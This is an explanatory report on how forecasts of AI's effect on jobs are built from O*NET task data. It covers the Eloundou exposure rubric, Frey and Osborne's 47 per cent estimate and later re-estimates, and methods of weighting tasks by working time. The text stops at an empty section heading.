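# Measuring what professionals actually do to forecast AI substitution

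## How automation forecasts describe a job

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change employment usually start from written descriptions of occupations. A researcher takes the list of an occupation's tasks, judges which ones AI could do or speed up, and combines the judgements into a single score. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) notes that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on such measures to describe which workers AI may affect. Anyone who uses such a score to plan training places, staffing or a career needs to know how much of a profession's work consists of the tasks AI can do.

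A task list shows what people do but not how long they spend doing it. Other researchers have measured the hours directly by following professionals through the working day, reading the timestamps in their software or adding up their invoices. Where such records exist, they can be used to check the forecast.

### The task view of work

In a 2003 paper, the economist David Autor and colleagues popularised the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. They found that between 1960 and 1998 American work moved away from routine tasks and towards analytical and interpersonal ones, overwhelmingly within occupations and industries. According to *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of whole occupations would have missed most of this change, because job titles and their shares of employment held steady.

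Autor later defined a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation*, a literature review by the research group Epoch AI, uses secretaries and software engineers to show why the distinction between tasks and occupations matters. Technology has dramatically changed the tasks of both, but both occupations still exist.

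"Automating a task" can mean that a machine performs it outright, that a worker performs it faster with help, or that a less skilled worker can now perform it. The difference matters in economic models of automation, but Epoch AI found that much of the research measuring automation does not carefully separate the three. A high automation score may therefore be consistent with very different outcomes for workers in that job.

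### How O*NET is built

Almost all empirical research on tasks draws on O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. The department did not design it to forecast automation. A 2021 O*NET filing lists its users as people making career decisions, public agencies choosing which training to fund, and employers making staffing and training decisions. According to a later filing, for 2024 to 2027, O*NET's estimates help distinguish occupations but may not capture all the subtle differences between jobs in different industries.

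O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 task statements in its latest release, each belonging to exactly one occupation. Those for survey researchers, for example, include consulting clients about what a survey needs and monitoring its progress against response rates. Several studies from 2026 use an earlier release with 18,796 statements.

To find out what part these tasks play in the job, O*NET's contractor draws a random sample of workplaces and then a random sample of workers within them. Each worker receives one of three questionnaires, all with the same task questions. O*NET considers an occupation complete once it has at least 15 valid returns of each questionnaire, so workers' task ratings normally come from at least 45 people. Where an occupation is small or its members are hard to reach, O*NET instead recruits experts who have worked in the occupation for at least a year and have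 five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. The August 2025 ratings for survey researchers in the sample rows from O*NET come from 25 or 26 such experts.

O*NET's *Task Ratings* file lists respondents' ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency. Relevance is the share of respondents who consider the task part of the job. Importance is the average rating on a five-point scale, and the questionnaire does not define "importance" further. Frequency has seven possible answers, listed in O*NET's *Task Categories*, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". O*NET calls a task "core" if its relevance is at least 67 per cent and its mean importance is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise.

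No scale records how long a task takes. A worker who makes a five-minute phone call every day and one who spends three hours a day on data analysis both tick "daily". The importance rating does not show time spent either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that cleaning instruments and cutting hair are both rated highly important for barbers, who probably spend far longer cutting hair. A professor may spend much of the week on emails that matter little to the job.

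### The 2023 benchmark

The most influential method of scoring O*NET tasks for AI comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. The authors worked at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, and the journal *Science* published a version of the paper in 2024. They asked whether access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality meant that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. A task that passes this test has "exposure" to AI. Raters sorted tasks into four classes:

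- E0, no exposure. The model saves less than half the time, or it lowers the quality of the result. Tasks that need a high degree of human contact, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure. A general chat tool on its own halves the time. Typical cases are writing or editing text and code, translating, and summarising documents of medium length.
- E2, exposure through added software. The chat tool alone is not enough, but a rater can easily imagine software built on top of it that would halve the time, for instance a tool that searches an organisation's own documents.
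- E3, exposure through images. The saving depends on a system that can also read, caption and create pictures. The authors merged this class with E2 in all their analyses.

The rubric's worked examples show how generous E2 can be. Prescribing medication, a task of allergists, is E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions, although a doctor still has to make the decision. Negotiating contracts is also E2, on the reasoning that each party could describe its position to a model, which would then resolve the dispute. According to the rubric, many people would first have to accept new tools.

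Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily, and set it high because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than estimated.

The main version of the measure gives an E1 task a score of 1, an E2 or E3 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. The 0.5 for tasks that need further software, called the integration credit, reflects the extra investment required. It does not mean that the task would take half as long. Mouchel and colleagues argue that the size of the credit is a choice that no data can settle, and the results change with it.

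Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both applied the rubric. The human raters were the authors and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but knew little about most occupations. They mostly rated general work activities without seeing which occupations these belonged to. For example, O*NET attaches executing sales or other financial transactions both to gambling cage workers, who do it in person, and to online merchants, who do it at a computer. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 65.6 per cent of the time on the full classification, with E2 and E3 merged, and 82.1 per cent of the time on whether a task had any exposure at all.

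With the half credit, *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent of tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed. The paper's later version estimates that a plain chat tool alone could affect more than half of the tasks in 1.8 per cent of jobs. The share rises to just over 46 per cent when existing and expected software counts in full.

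These scores are still the standard benchmark. Mouchel and colleagues cite employment analyses from 2026 that use them, and the AI company Anthropic uses them as a filter in its measure of how people use its chatbot Claude. But the raters had to imagine a system that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. For their own 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues told raters to assume a system that plans, browses the web and uses ordinary office software through the worker's own access. Some tasks that needed added software in 2023, such as those that depend on current facts, now need none.

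### From task scores to an occupation score

An exposure index is a weighted sum:

occupation exposure = sum over all tasks of (task weight × task exposure)

The task weights within an occupation add up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues gave each core task a weight of 1 and each supplemental task 0.5, then scaled the weights to that total. Other researchers have weighted tasks by importance, frequency or some mixture of O*NET's ratings.

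The way tasks are weighted can change a profession's exposure score even when the tasks and the AI's abilities stay the same. For example, an invented profession has ten tasks, six core and four supplemental, and raters place four of the ten in E1 and the rest in E0. If every task counts equally, exposure is 40 per cent. If core tasks have a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5, the total weight is 8. Exposure is then 50 per cent if the four exposed tasks are all core (4 out of 8) and 25 per cent if they are all supplemental (2 out of 8). If tasks are weighted by working time and the four exposed tasks fill 15 per cent of the week, exposure is 15 per cent.

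Eloundou and colleagues conceded that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gave "some curious results", including reasonably high exposure for barbers, but they found no significant change in their findings when they reran one set of analyses with O*NET's importance ratings as weights. Better weights need information about how long tasks take, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have tried to estimate for nearly 18,000 tasks with the help of language models.

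A weighted sum also works only if the list covers the job and its tasks can be separated. Some tasks can't start until others are finished, and competent work may depend on skills that nobody wrote down. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the task breakdown does not represent how people in an occupation mostly work.

### From exposed hours to jobs

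Even a perfect exposure score would not by itself forecast employment. For an engineer who writes inspection reports, the task is exposed if AI could halve the time it takes. Adoption begins when the engineer or the firm uses AI for reports. Substitution happens when AI does writing that the engineer would otherwise have done. An engineer who writes the whole report and then asks a chatbot for comments has adopted AI without substitution. Displacement happens when engineers lose jobs or hours, or the firm does not hire someone it would have hired, because AI does the writing. If the engineer spends the time saved on more inspections, there is substitution but no displacement.

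Eloundou and colleagues were explicit that their measure does not distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that displaces them. To get from exposure to hours, a forecaster needs further quantities:

share of hours saved = sum over all tasks of (time share × adoption × time reduction)

Time share is the fraction of working time that the task takes. Adoption is the fraction of that work for which people use AI. Time reduction is the fraction of time that AI saves on that work, after subtracting the time people spend instructing it and checking the result. Instructing and checking can take a lot of time. Eloundou and colleagues observe that a model's usefulness in legal work depends on whether lawyers can trust its output without going back to the original documents.

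In the invented profession, the four exposed tasks take up 15 per cent of the week, or six hours out of 40. If everyone uses AI for them and it halves the time they take, the saving is 0.15 × 1 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent of hours (three hours a week). At half adoption, the saving is one and a half hours. A forecaster who mistook 40 per cent of tasks for 40 per cent of time would have predicted a saving of 20 per cent, or eight hours, at full adoption.

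Halving the time is also optimistic compared with the experimental results so far. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. A 30 per cent rise in output per hour cuts the time needed for the same work by about 23 per cent, whereas halving the time requires a 100 per cent rise. The experiments mostly tested simple tasks and models that newer systems have since overtaken, so AI may save more time today. The results are still a reason to use a measured reduction in the formula where one exists. With a reduction of 23 per cent, the saving in the invented profession falls from 7.5 to about 3.5 per cent of hours.

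The number of jobs then depends on how much of the service people buy. Suppose 1,000 people work in the profession and AI saves the full 7.5 per cent. If demand is fixed, 925 people working their old hours can meet it, and 75 jobs are surplus. But if labour is the only cost and clients receive the whole saving, the price falls by 7.5 per cent, and clients may buy more. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. With a constant elasticity *e*, the number of jobs is 1,000 × 0.925^(1 − *e*).

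| Response of demand to the lower price | Elasticity | Jobs, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 925 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 962 |
| Proportional | 1 | 1,000 |
| Strong | 2 | 1,081 |

Employment stays the same if clients buy about 8.1 per cent more of the service. That increase is harder to achieve if labour is only part of the cost. If wages are half the price, the same saving lowers the price by only 3.75 per cent, and the elasticity of demand must be about 2 to keep all 1,000 people in work.

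del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the same mechanism without numbers and add others. Cheaper services leave buyers with money to spend in other sectors, and a technology may create new occupations. Much also turns on how readily a machine can stand in for a person. They contrast self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilot systems, which make pilots more valuable.

Small time savings are also hard to turn into fewer jobs. Saving three hours a week for each of 1,000 employees at a large firm frees up the equivalent of 75 full-time jobs. In an office of four people, the same saving frees up 12 hours, less than a third of one job, and the office may use that time to shorten a waiting list or cut overtime. It may also decide not to replace somebody who retires, which is a form of displacement even though nobody is dismissed.

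### Ways of recording working time

O*NET lacks one quantity in this calculation, time share, and general surveys do not supply it either. The American Time Use Survey has recorded how Americans spend their day for over two decades, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that its categories are too coarse to separate one work task from another. More detailed records come from five main sources.

- In a time-motion study, an observer follows a worker and times each activity. The method captures interruptions, conversations and work away from a screen. It takes an hour of an observer's time for every hour of work, so samples tend to be small, and people may behave differently while someone is watching.
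- Work sampling replaces continuous observation with checks at random moments. If 150 of 1,000 checks find workers busy with a task, its time share is about 15 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points if the checks are independent. One observer can cover many workers this way, though isolated checks do not show how long any single activity lasted.
- An audit log is the timestamped record that software keeps of each user action, such as opening a patient's chart in an electronic health record. It can cover thousands of people for months at little cost. It contains nothing about work away from the software, and a researcher has to decide how to count the gaps between clicks.
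- In a diary, workers write down their own activities, either as the day goes on or from memory afterwards. Diaries can include thinking, travel and work at home, which an observer or a log may miss. Their accuracy depends on recall and on how candid people are about their day.
- Billing records show the time that professionals such as lawyers and consultants charge to clients, often with a description of the work. Firms keep them for years, for reasons that have nothing to do with research. They usually leave out time that nobody pays for, and people who earn by the hour have a financial interest in what they enter.

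These records rarely follow O*NET's task list. An observer may write down "talking with patient" while a doctor takes a history, explains a diagnosis and advises on treatment, which a task list may treat as separate tasks. A researcher using the observed minutes as task weights must first decide how to divide them among the tasks.

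## The 47 per cent forecast and its re-estimates

The best-known forecast of job automation, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. It scored whole occupations rather than individual tasks. A later version was published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2017. By August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations on Google Scholar, according to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019), and other researchers had applied its scores to countries from Finland to South Africa.

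Three economists in Germany combined the same scores with a survey of what individual workers do and found only 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk. Their estimate and the 47 per cent forecast are based on the same expert judgements about 70 occupations.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne started with the 2010 version of O*NET and merged its detailed occupations into 702 that had employment figures. These covered about 97 per cent of American employment.

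They then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford University. They read each occupation's description and task list and asked whether its tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they judged every task automatable, and otherwise a 0. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Coelli and Borland count 37 with a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals, and accountants and auditors. Surgeons, lawyers, hairdressers and waiters were among the 33 with a 0.

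To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed characteristics that O*NET records for every occupation. They chose nine, which stood for three kinds of work that machines did badly in 2013:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

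O*NET rates most of these by level. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and open-heart surgery of a high one.

A classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from examples, then looked for a pattern linking the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It assigns each occupation a number *f*, which is higher the more the ratings resemble those of the automatable examples, and converts it into a probability:

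probability of computerisation = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives 50 per cent, an *f* of 2 gives 88 per cent and an *f* of −2 gives 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, in which the effect of one rating can depend on the others. In a simpler logistic regression, each rating adds a fixed amount to *f*.

Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one random occupation labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, the classifier gives the automatable one the higher probability about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for logistic regression. The labels therefore follow a pattern in O*NET's ratings, but the test can't establish that they are correct, because the same experts labelled both halves.

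Finally, Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more as "high risk" and added up the workers in them, who made up 47 per cent of the total. Another 19 per cent of workers were in medium-risk occupations and 33 per cent in low-risk ones. The high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Strictly, 47 per cent is the share of workers whose occupations have O*NET ratings similar to those of occupations that a group of experts considered fully automatable.

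### The cut-off and the labels

The total depends heavily on the cut-off, which is arbitrary. Coelli and Borland recalculated the total for other cut-offs. They counted only employees, so their figure at 0.7 differs slightly from the original.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US employees at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% |
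| 0.95 | 16.7% |

Coelli and Borland also question the labels. O*NET's tasks for accountants and auditors include interviewing workers, advising management and designing record-keeping systems, and it is hard to see how a group could have judged all of them automatable in 2013. The wording of the question may have contributed, because the experts assumed that big data was available and so set aside the work of gathering it, which is a large part of many professional jobs. Twelve of the 13 professional and technical occupations with a label of 1 have average or above-average O*NET scores for "getting information".

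The classifier sometimes contradicted the experts. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, the experts labelled restaurant servers 0, but the classifier gave them a probability of 94 per cent. They labelled surveyors 1, and the classifier gave them 38 per cent. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, count the waiters as a success for the algorithm because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, later opened. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is much weaker evidence that machines can do everything waiters do in other restaurants.

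The scores for manual work are also inconsistent. Frey and Osborne had described dexterity and cramped workplaces as obstacles to automation, but Coelli and Borland found that occupations requiring more dexterity or more work in cramped spaces tended to have higher probabilities of automation. They trace this to the experts' labelling of sheet metal workers, sewing machine operators and several kinds of driver as automatable.

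### From 47 to 9 per cent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same job. They turned to PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which individual workers report what they do at work. Their method had four steps:

1. They gave each American worker in the survey the 2013 probability for the worker's occupation. The survey data identified only broad occupational groups, so each worker received several candidate probabilities from the detailed occupations in the group.
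2. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the probability from the worker's tasks, such as selling, influencing people or using the hands. The model also included sex, education, income, skills, industry and firm size.
3. They compared the prediction for each worker with the candidates, gave more weight to the candidates closest to it, and fitted the model again. They repeated this until the weights settled.
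4. They counted the workers whose predicted probability was at least 70 per cent.

The result for the United States was 9 per cent. Applying the American model to workers' answers in other countries gave an average of 9 per cent across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

The calculation used no new judgement about technology. Most of Frey and Osborne's probabilities are near 0 or 1, but most of those from the worker survey are in the middle. Because the cut-off for high risk is 0.7, moving scores towards the middle removes many workers from the high-risk group, even if average risk stays the same.

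Arntz and colleagues attribute the shift to variation within occupations. Suppose an occupation has 100 people and an 80 per cent probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high-risk. Now suppose a survey shows that 40 of them work alone on routine records and have a probability of 98 per cent, while the other 60 also deal with clients and have a probability of 68 per cent. The average is still 80 per cent, but only 40 people count as high-risk.

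Scores can also move to the middle because a survey is too coarse. Suppose two occupations of equal size belong to the same broad group, one with a 95 per cent probability of automation and the other with 35 per cent, and everyone within each occupation does identical work. If the survey's questions do not distinguish the two occupations, the model predicts about 65 per cent for everyone in both. The share at high risk falls from half to zero without any variation within either occupation. Coelli and Borland believe that this explains most of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent. The survey data distinguish only 39 occupational groups, and the task questions do not separate routine jobs well from non-routine manual jobs.

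Arntz and colleagues do have evidence from a different survey with detailed occupation codes. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks have a 98 per cent probability of automation in the 2013 study, but only 24 per cent of them can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whose probability is 92 per cent, the share is 4 per cent. These figures give good reason to doubt that either occupation is fully automatable. They are weaker evidence of variation within an occupation, because nearly all salespeople have the same obstacle to automation. They also don't show how much time the contact takes, and a clerk who meets a colleague once a week may spend almost all the remaining hours on records.

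### Objections to the lower figure

Osborne and Frey replied to the 9 per cent estimate in 2018, objecting to its use of workers' personal characteristics. In its model, a female taxi driver with a doctorate appears safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, although both do the same work. Pay and education may partly stand in for tasks that the survey does not ask about. For example, better-paid accountants may do more advisory work. But the model is then inferring tasks from workers' characteristics, which a survey of actual tasks was supposed to avoid.

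In *Automation, skills use and training*, the OECD researchers Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same survey as Arntz and colleagues, but with finer occupational categories and questions closer to Frey and Osborne's three kinds of difficult work. According to Osborne and Frey, the paper also left out demographic variables. Its estimate was 14 per cent on average across countries and, as Hyee reports in a later OECD publication, 10 per cent for the United States. The US figure is close to the 9 per cent of Arntz and colleagues, so the demographic variables probably explain little of the gap with 47 per cent.

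The OECD's headline estimate of 14 per cent also depends on the cut-off, since it counts only jobs with a probability of automation above 70 per cent. Osborne and Frey point out that another 32 per cent of jobs had a probability between 50 and 70 per cent, and that the median job had 48 per cent. About half of all jobs were therefore near or above even odds, which a reader of the headline alone would miss.

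Osborne and Frey also doubt that work within an occupation varies enough to matter. They argue that one cashier or truck driver does much the same work as another, and that firms can simplify work to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

Workers in the same occupation can differ in how easily technology could replace them. In 2022 the sociologist Michael Handel, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, noted that some estimates count all three million driver/sales workers and truck drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks. Only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks or tractor-trailers, and some of those, such as drivers of cement trucks, do not work the long motorway routes best suited to the technology. Handel also noted that software may replace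 accountants who mainly prepare tax filings and leave others unaffected.

The tractor example still matters, because a survey describes how firms organise work today. If a firm moves client contact from 60 bookkeepers to ten, the other 50 lose the face-to-face work that protected them. The survey method treats the current mix of tasks as fixed, so it probably understates the risk where employers can easily reorganise it.

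Osborne and Frey's remaining argument is that their classifier predicted held-back labels better than the OECD's linear model did. That is a reason to prefer it as a summary of the experts' opinions about 70 occupations, but if the experts were wrong about accountants, a more accurate summary of their opinions will be wrong about accountants too.

### Observing tasks in English general practice

Osborne later worked on *The Future of Healthcare* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), a study of how much of the work in England's general practices (the local surgeries where patients first see a doctor) could be automated with existing technology. The study began with direct observation by Matthew Willis, who visited six practices over 12 months and spent more than 350 hours observing every type of staff. At the end of each visit, staff discussed the findings in focus groups. The researchers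 also used an online survey of primary care workers to check that the task descriptions were accurate and named the right staff.

The team therefore took its task list from the workplaces themselves and scored the tasks for automation with a method similar to the 2013 one. Academics and industry experts in machine learning, robotics and AI rated how automatable a wide range of tasks were, including some outside healthcare. The team described each task by the skills, knowledge and abilities that O*NET associates with it, trained a model on the experts' ratings, and used the model to score the tasks seen in the practices.

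This time the experts rated individual tasks, which they could mark as partly automatable, rather than whole occupations. Willis and colleagues found that about 44 per cent of administrative and clerical tasks were mostly or completely automatable, but no occupation was entirely automatable. The most promising applications were answering the telephone, writing letters, scanning documents, monitoring email and filtering information. Willis and colleagues add that much of the work seems routine but is "full of complexities and exceptions".

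Their findings suggest that the all-or-nothing labels of 2013 describe office work poorly, because an occupation can contain many automatable tasks and still need a person for the rest.

The 44 per cent is a share of tasks, not time, although the researchers watched people work for hundreds of hours. The automatable tasks may take up very little of the administrative week if they are mostly occasional jobs such as counting stock, or more than half of it if they include phone calls and letters.

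### Workers' own ratings in the UK

Newer indices for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, still use surveys to capture differences between workers. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) builds the Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI) from the British Skills and Employment Surveys. In the 2023–24 round, nearly 5,800 people rated how important each of up to 44 activities, from carrying heavy objects to writing long documents, was to their job. The index weights each activity by its rating: 1 for essential, 0.75 for very important, 0.5 for fairly important, 0.25 for not very important and 0 for not at all important.

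Commercial language models scored exposure using an adapted version of the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. Henseke and colleagues lowered the required time saving from 50 to 25 per cent and counted only the saving beyond what existing software already provides. Because an activity such as "problem solving" covers many smaller ones, the models gave a probability for each class instead of choosing one. They rated every activity separately for 25 broad occupational groups, for 1,100 combinations in total.

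The index weights these scores by each worker's own importance ratings, so two people with the same job title can have different exposure. Suppose a job has two activities, writing with an exposure of 0.8 and lifting with an exposure of 0. A worker who rates writing as essential and lifting as not at all important scores 0.8. A colleague who rates writing as fairly important and lifting as essential scores (0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5, or about 0.27. An index based on occupational averages would give both the same score, as it would a junior and a senior lawyer.

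Henseke and colleagues found some exposure in 94 per cent of UK jobs in 2023–24, but only 13 per cent scored above 0.5 on the exposure index and none was fully exposed. The index has some practical validity, since an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between workers, raised the predicted probability that a worker reported using AI by 12 percentage points. Adding older exposure measures did not significantly improve that prediction.

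The most exposed British jobs were mainly in highly skilled scientific and technical professions, whereas Frey and Osborne found that risk fell steeply as wages and education rose. They had assumed that creative and social intelligence would protect professional work for decades, and put paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk. Frey and Osborne measured full automation while the British study measured time savings, but the reversal shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date when the technology changes.

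GAISI improves on occupational averages, but its importance ratings, like O*NET's, do not measure time. Its exposure scores vary only between the 25 occupational groups, so two accountants who both call writing essential receive the same score for it, even if one writes standard letters and the other writes expert evidence for a court.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

"Perhaps a decade or two" from 2013 means between 2023 and 2033. Most tests of the forecast cover only its early years. They can still show whether high-risk occupations did worse than the rest, as we would expect if the scores captured an important influence on employment.

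Coelli and Borland compared the scores with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 in 701 occupations. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk group and about 10.9 per cent in the other occupations, a difference too small to rule out chance. The number of personal care aides, an occupation classed as high-risk in the 2013 study, nearly doubled from 1.14 million to more than two million.

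The full range of probabilities predicted growth slightly better than the high-risk label did. Growth was about 6.6 percentage points lower for an occupation with a probability of 1 than for one with a probability of 0, a statistically significant difference. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations.

An older and simpler classification worked better. Since David Autor's work in 2003, economists have sorted occupations by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly cognitive or manual. Employment in routine cognitive occupations, such as office and sales jobs, grew by only about 1 per cent over the five years, against 11 or 12 per cent in the other three groups. Once Coelli and Borland took these groups into account, the 2013 probabilities were no longer significantly related to employment growth. The two measures overlap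 heavily, with 81 per cent of routine cognitive workers in Frey and Osborne's high-risk category. Any predictive value the scores had seems to come largely from identifying clerical and sales work, which economists already expected to do badly.

Handel's study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics covered the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as vulnerable. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a news summary of the study, lists 11 such occupations and reports that employment rose in many of them between 2008 and 2018. Handel compared employment growth in that decade with growth from 1999 to 2009 and with official projections for 2019 to 2029, and found little support for a general acceleration of job losses. The evidence from past employment deserves more weight than the projections, which are themselves forecasts. Handel also cites population growth as a reason an occupation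 may keep growing while machines take over some of its tasks.

Results from other countries give more support to the idea that risk scores contain useful information. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and by 18 per cent in low-risk jobs. Total employment rose in every country, and according to Hyee, countries with higher overall risk in 2012 did not have slower growth. The comparison used only 38 occupational groups and did not separate automation from other causes, such as trade or changes in what people buy. The results are consistent with a slow shift away from high-risk work, without the net job losses that many readers took the 47 per cent forecast to mean.

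Employment totals can also hide job losses when other people in the same occupation find work. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used monthly records by occupation from US state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. Adding a combination of several exposure scores to education, skills, season and region explained an additional 18 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk. Frank and colleagues conclude that different scores may capture different aspects of exposure, and that relying on any one of them is misleading. Their data end two years before the release of ChatGPT.

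## Weighting tasks by working time instead of counting them

An exposure index needs a weight for every task, and the usual weights mostly ignore how long the task takes. *GPTs are GPTs* gives a core task twice the weight of a supplemental one, regardless of the time spent on each. Two papers from 2026 instead estimate how workers in hundreds of US occupations divide their time among tasks. Both start from the same O*NET survey answers about how often workers do each task, but they can describe the same job in opposite ways.

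Both papers aim at the same quantity:

time share = (times per year × hours each time) / (total hours on all tasks)

O*NET's ratings show roughly how often people do a task, but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate the durations with the help of a language model. Neither team timed anyone at work, so both sets of time shares are modeled estimates.

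### Turning frequency answers into yearly counts

Researchers who use O*NET's frequency answers have to assign each one a number. Bouquet and Sheffi use the number of times a year, assuming 260 working days of eight hours. In 2022, Britain's statistics agency, the ONS, used a much flatter scale to estimate how much time people spend on environmental tasks. Each number on its scale is an estimate of the fraction of working time that a task of that frequency takes up.

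| O*NET answer | Bouquet and Sheffi: times per year | ONS: fraction of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 1 | 0.02 |
| More than yearly | 4 | 0.03 |
| More than monthly | 24 | 0.06 |
| More than weekly | 104 | 0.08 |
| Daily | 260 | 0.10 |
| Several times daily | 780 | 0.13 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 | 0.16 |

Workers who say that a task is not part of their job count as zero on both scales. Bouquet and Sheffi then average over workers and divide by the occupation's total:

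yearly count of a task = sum over answers of (share of workers giving the answer × times per year)

time share of a task = yearly count of the task / sum of the yearly counts of all tasks

They illustrate the method with farm labour contractors, who have seven tasks. It estimates that contractors supervise workers 471 times a year (24 per cent of the job), pay wages 343 times (17 per cent), and direct and transport workers to their sites 116 times (6 per cent). These figures look odd because few contractors can be paying wages more than once every working day, and a drive to a distant field counts the same as a single payment. The survey sample is also small. The standard error for paying wages is 7.3 percentage points, so its share could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 32 per cent.

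Bouquet and Sheffi defend treating all tasks as equally long by arguing that frequency varies far more than duration. They think one task is unlikely to take more than ten times as long as another, whereas their yearly frequency values differ by a factor of up to 2,080. They tested the assumption by counting each occurrence of every non-routine task as twice as long as a routine one. The original shares still explained 86 per cent of the variation in the new shares, but this fell to 56 per cent when they made non-routine tasks five times as long.

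That test is fairly lenient, because it lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same amount. A three-hour analysis and a five-minute client call may both be non-routine, though the analysis takes 36 times as long. Task frequencies within a single job can also span a much narrower range than 2,080 to one. Farm labour contractors do their most frequent task only about four times as often as their least frequent, so a tenfold difference in duration could easily reverse the order of the two. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their shares may give too little weight to rare but lengthy "deep work".

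The ONS made its scale flat, with a ratio of eight to one between the highest and lowest values, because frequent tasks can be short and rare ones long. A task that somebody does every hour may take five minutes each time, or 8.3 per cent of the day, while a yearly task such as compiling an annual report may take several days. Even so, the ONS describes its numbers as "fairly arbitrary". Bouquet and Sheffi tested two alternatives to their original scale. One reduced the ratio to 100 to one and gave almost the same shares. The other, which assumed a 365-day year and raised the values for monthly and weekly tasks, matched the original less well. Both were still much steeper than the ONS scale.

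An older method, from *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016), lets the scale differ between occupations. It requires only that more frequent tasks never receive less time than rarer ones and that related occupations have similar scales, and a computer then chooses the values that fit best. For judges, it gave 10.1 per cent of the job to reading pleadings and motions, 4.0 per cent to sentencing and 2.7 per cent to performing weddings. This method also uses no data on how long tasks take, and it assumes that a weekly task never takes up more of the week than a daily one.

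Bouquet and Sheffi's method is easy to reproduce, and Mouchel and colleagues use its time shares in their exposure index. It covers 661 occupations because O*NET lacks enough usable answers from workers in the others.

### Estimating how long each task takes

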